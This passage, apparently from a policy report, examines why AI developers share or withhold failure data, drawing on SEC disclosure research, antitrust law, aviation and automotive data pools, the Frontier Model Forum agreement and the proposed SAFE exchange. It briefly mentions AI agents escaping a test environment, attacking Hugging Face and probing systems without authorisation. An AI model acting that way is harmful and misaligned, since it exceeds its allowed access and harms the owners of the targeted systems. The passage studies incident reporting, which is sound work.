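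Companies can also use failure data to train their software. If A's record includes the sensor recordings, B can train on them, and the record might be worth $6 million to B. If a third of that gain comes at A's expense, an exchange would bring each company $3 million instead of $1 million, but each would also save $3 million instead of $2 million by withholding its record. The joint gain from an exchange is therefore largest for the most useful records, but so is the incentive to withhold them.

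Some companies have a reason to warn a rival about a failure even if they get nothing in return. For example, if one company's delivery robot injures a child and the city bans all delivery robots, its competitors lose their business too.

### Fines, repeated dealings and restricted access

A reporting mandate makes withholding failure data more expensive. If a developer faces a $5 million fine and a 50% chance of getting caught, withholding costs it $2.5 million on average, which is more than the cost of sending the record. But competitors can learn from the record only if it reaches them. California keeps developers' incident reports out of public view, so a developer bears the cost of reporting while its rivals learn almost nothing.

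Repeated dealings can make sharing worthwhile even without a fine. Suppose companies A and B agree to exchange records every year and to stop for good if either withholds. Sharing brings each company $1 million a year, while withholding brings $3 million once and nothing afterwards. Sharing pays at least as well as withholding if the arrangement has at least a two-thirds chance of continuing each year.

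That calculation assumes cheating is obvious, but a company that receives no record can't easily tell whether its partner withheld one or had no failures. If B notices only one in ten of A's omissions, the chance of continuing has to be about 95%. AI developers who expect one company to pull far ahead within a few years may not value future exchanges that highly.

An operator can also restrict the records to companies that contribute. A would then no longer gain $3 million by withholding, because it would receive no records. This makes sharing worthwhile if B is also contributing, but it doesn't give anybody a reason to go first. A could qualify by sending its least interesting failure, unless the operator sets a minimum standard. The rule would also shut out people who need warnings but have few failures to offer, such as independent researchers and small businesses that use the robots.

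### What companies tell their investors

Publicly traded companies already have to tell investors about some of their problems. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) measured how often these disclosures identify AI incidents.

Chincholikar and Chawla started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to July 2026 in the AI Incident Database and kept those involving companies listed in the United States. This left 307 incidents at 21 companies, with Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounting for more than three-quarters of the incidents. The study excluded private companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic. Chincholikar and Chawla then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for the 12 months after each incident.

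Only four incidents (1.3%) appeared specifically in the filings. For another three, the company mentioned a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly identifying the incident. In 278 cases the filings contained only general language about a similar technology or harm, and in 22 they contained nothing related. The general language matched both the technology and the kind of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases.

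Most of the failures that companies did disclose involved large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment connected to Cruise. By contrast, none of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI led to a specific disclosure or a related legal disclosure.

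The search seems reliable. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents that had seemed undisclosed and found no missed disclosures.

Companies can reasonably reply that securities law requires them to disclose only material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider important. A chatbot's wrong answer rarely matters to someone deciding whether to buy Alphabet shares. Chincholikar and Chawla accept this, and say their results do not imply that any company broke the law. They did not search press releases or company websites, where some companies may have discussed the incidents.

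The study also could not count failures that companies kept secret, because all 307 incidents were already public. It is good evidence that investors' documents are a poor source of incident records, but weak evidence of concealment. The redactions in federal crash reports and OpenAI's silence about the German wiki are more direct evidence that companies withhold details.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of more than 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of these disclosures were generic. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues propose that the SEC define which AI incidents are material, drawing on its 2023 rule for cybersecurity incidents. Such a rule could reveal more incidents, but filings that tell investors the likely financial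 damage may still omit the logs that engineers at rival companies need.

### What antitrust law allows

Companies sometimes cite antitrust law as a reason not to share failure data. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing without examining its effects, but they judge most information exchanges under the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against benefits. They consider what the companies exchange, how recent and specific the information is, and how many companies compete in the market.

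If two AI developers tell each other next month's prices, each can raise its own with less fear that the other will undercut it. If they share release plans, each can delay an expensive improvement without falling behind. A record of how an agent escaped from a test environment is much less useful for either purpose. It can still reveal an unreleased model's abilities or launch date, so an exchange should remove those details. Sharing the record is also different from agreeing to delay new models because of it.

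US agencies currently offer little general guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024. The law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* says the lack of a replacement has left businesses more uncertain. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance, and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) lists information and data sharing among the topics. The agencies were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

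Cybersecurity offers a precedent for sharing failure data among competitors. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the antitrust agencies once described properly structured exchanges of technical threat information as "not likely to raise antitrust concerns". While it remains in force, the 2015 cybersecurity law exempts such exchanges from antitrust law. Both the agencies' statement and the 2015 law apply more clearly to software flaws than to what a developer learns about a model's training.

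In the second half of 2026, most of the public argument was about a more restrictive kind of cooperation, a coordinated slowdown in development. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow it, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. A September 18 lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of a pact to slow development, according to a blog post by Hetzscholdt (2026).

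The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate releases for safety need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the DOJ says in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another said a 1978 Supreme Court case, *National Society of Professional Engineers*, might make it hard for companies to justify harm to competition by citing safety benefits.

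These objections apply much less to an exchange of incident records, because nobody has to agree to produce less or release later. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Enforcers have not promised as much, and a senior US official said they needed to hear more about possible collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Companies therefore have good reason to ask for a business review letter, but antitrust law seems a weak reason to share nothing.

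### ASIAS: airlines pool their flight data

American airlines have pooled safety data since 2007 through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds the airlines' data with identifying details removed and combines it with data from the FAA, manufacturers and public sources.

The *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013), a government audit, describes two of the voluntary programmes involved. In one, airlines routinely collect digital data from their flights, and in the other, employees report safety problems. The flight data are especially valuable because they cover ordinary flights as well as close calls, so they provide a measure of exposure that employees' reports lack.

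Before 2008, airlines had no robust way to compare their safety measures with the rest of the industry, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. Since 2010, ASIAS has let each airline compare itself with an anonymous average. An airline might learn, for example, that its aircraft trigger twice as many ground-proximity warnings per thousand landings as the average, without learning which rival does best.

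ASIAS's *History* records several results. An analysis of warnings that aircraft were too close to the ground led a joint government and industry team to adopt three safety measures. In 2014 the team adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without a prior accident or incident. The same year, the FAA used the data to warn airlines about attempted take-offs without flaps, the wing panels that provide extra lift at low speed. Near-miss data should make it possible to act before an accident in this way, although nobody can say how many crashes the measures prevented.

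Mark reports in *NBAA Encourages Members to Participate in Safety Data Sharing* that about 11 years after the programme began, its members included 47 airlines, 88 business aviation operators and 12 universities. The NBAA, which represents business aviation, says sharing is particularly valuable for operators whose own flights produce too little data to reveal their risks.

Airlines also have unusually strong incentives to share failure data. They buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers, so one airline's close call is often relevant to another. Flight data reveal few trade secrets, and a crash can make passengers afraid to fly with any airline. AI developers, by contrast, build their own models, and their logs may reveal much of what makes those models competitive.

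### PARTS: carmakers pool their vehicle data

In 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and several carmakers set up a similar programme, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). MITRE runs this one too. According to NHTSA's *PARTS* page, thirteen carmakers that account for about 90% of new vehicle sales in the United States have contributed data. They receive anonymous combined results and can compare their own vehicles with the average.

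The government pays the full cost, and carmakers can leave at any time. Each participant, including NHTSA, has one vote on a board that acts only by consensus. This probably makes companies more willing to join, but it also lets a single carmaker block a study it expects to be embarrassing.

For a study published in January 2025, carmakers supplied data on 98 million vehicles, which MITRE linked to about 21 million police crash reports. Automatic emergency braking reduced crashes into the back of another vehicle by 49%, and by up to 52% in newer models, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). Pedestrian emergency braking reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with non-motorists by only 9%, according to an earlier version of NHTSA's *PARTS* page.

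General Motors and NHTSA employees led the group behind PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), with contributors from Ford, Honda, Hyundai and other rival carmakers. In the analysis, emergency braking was associated with a 55% reduction in rear-end crashes that caused moderate or worse injuries.

PARTS (2025) also pooled mileage data, the measure of exposure that NHTSA declined to require in its crash-reporting order. It used mileage to estimate a 50% reduction in rear-end crashes, close to the 48% from an established method that relies on crash data. Carmakers can evidently share mileage when an independent operator protects it.

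However, PARTS does not require carmakers to reveal their own failures. They mainly supply lists of the equipment on each vehicle, while the crash data comes from police files. That may help explain why Tesla, which withholds most of the context in its public crash reports, contributes. The studies can show that pedestrian braking works less well than rear-end braking, but an engineer could not use them to find out whether a camera misses people under umbrellas.

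### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI developers' main exchange began in March 2025, when all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricts the exchange to members and to three kinds of information:

- Flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks.
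- Threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or autonomous behaviour.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first stage. The agreement limits the use of failure data to safety and security. A Frontier Model Forum brief from May 2026 says that members may use the data they receive to design evaluations and to generate artificial training data that fixes known safety gaps. The limit should reduce the sender's competitive loss, but a sender would find it hard to check how a rival had used the data.

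In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security flaws and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the information-sharing agreement to develop datasets for testing how models handle prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses. It planned to try sharing with other AI companies.

The report gives no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell whether members shared a few records or thousands, or whether one company supplied most of them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, had called the details of how the agreement was used "unclear" in November 2025. It also found no public evidence that xAI, which was not a member, systematically shared incident data with other companies. Publishing the yearly number of records, without company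 names, would reveal almost nothing of commercial value.

The Hugging Face attack would fit the agreement's third category because it involved both hacking and autonomous behaviour. But Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists no update later than May 2026, two months before the attack, so it offers no evidence of whether OpenAI warned the other members about the agents' messages in June.

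### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) framework would collect fuller records, but it still lacked a safe harbor in August 2026. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others drafted it, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for comment on August 4.

Members would report when an AI system accesses somebody else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would also report some near misses. An agent's belief that it was in a simulation would not remove the duty to report. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) says that members would have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, permissions and login details. Cybersecurity Dive adds a deadline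 for notifying customers:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | 4 business days |
| Publish preliminary facts, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach and run from its discovery, OpenAI would have sent SAFE a report by August 18, more than three weeks before it told the Australian government. It is less clear whether SAFE would have covered the June alert at OpenAI, because the activity known then involved the company's own test and servers.

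The four exchanges differ most in how much they ask companies to reveal. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| | ASIAS | PARTS | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies supply | Flight data and employees' reports | Vehicle equipment and some mileage | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Incidents and some near misses |
| Members receive | Comparison with an anonymous average | Comparison with an anonymous average | The shared information | Analysis and recommended controls |
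| The public sees | Some findings and safety alerts | Published studies | Brief progress reports | Preliminary facts about some incidents |
| Measure of exposure | Yes | Yes | None published | – |

SAFE's supporters say they modelled it on NASA's reporting system for pilots. A pilot's report stays anonymous and can prevent a fine, but a SAFE member might have to publish its failure within a month and would get no special legal protection. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share, but the proposal's supporters may not be the companies with the most to lose from sharing.

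Hugging Face helped draft the SAFE proposal after OpenAI's agents had attacked the company, and CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks. Both would benefit from other companies' reports. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused several of the year's best-known incidents, were not members of the alliance behind SAFE when it published the draft. Without them, many companies would be willing to receive reports through the exchange, but it would have few of the records they most need.
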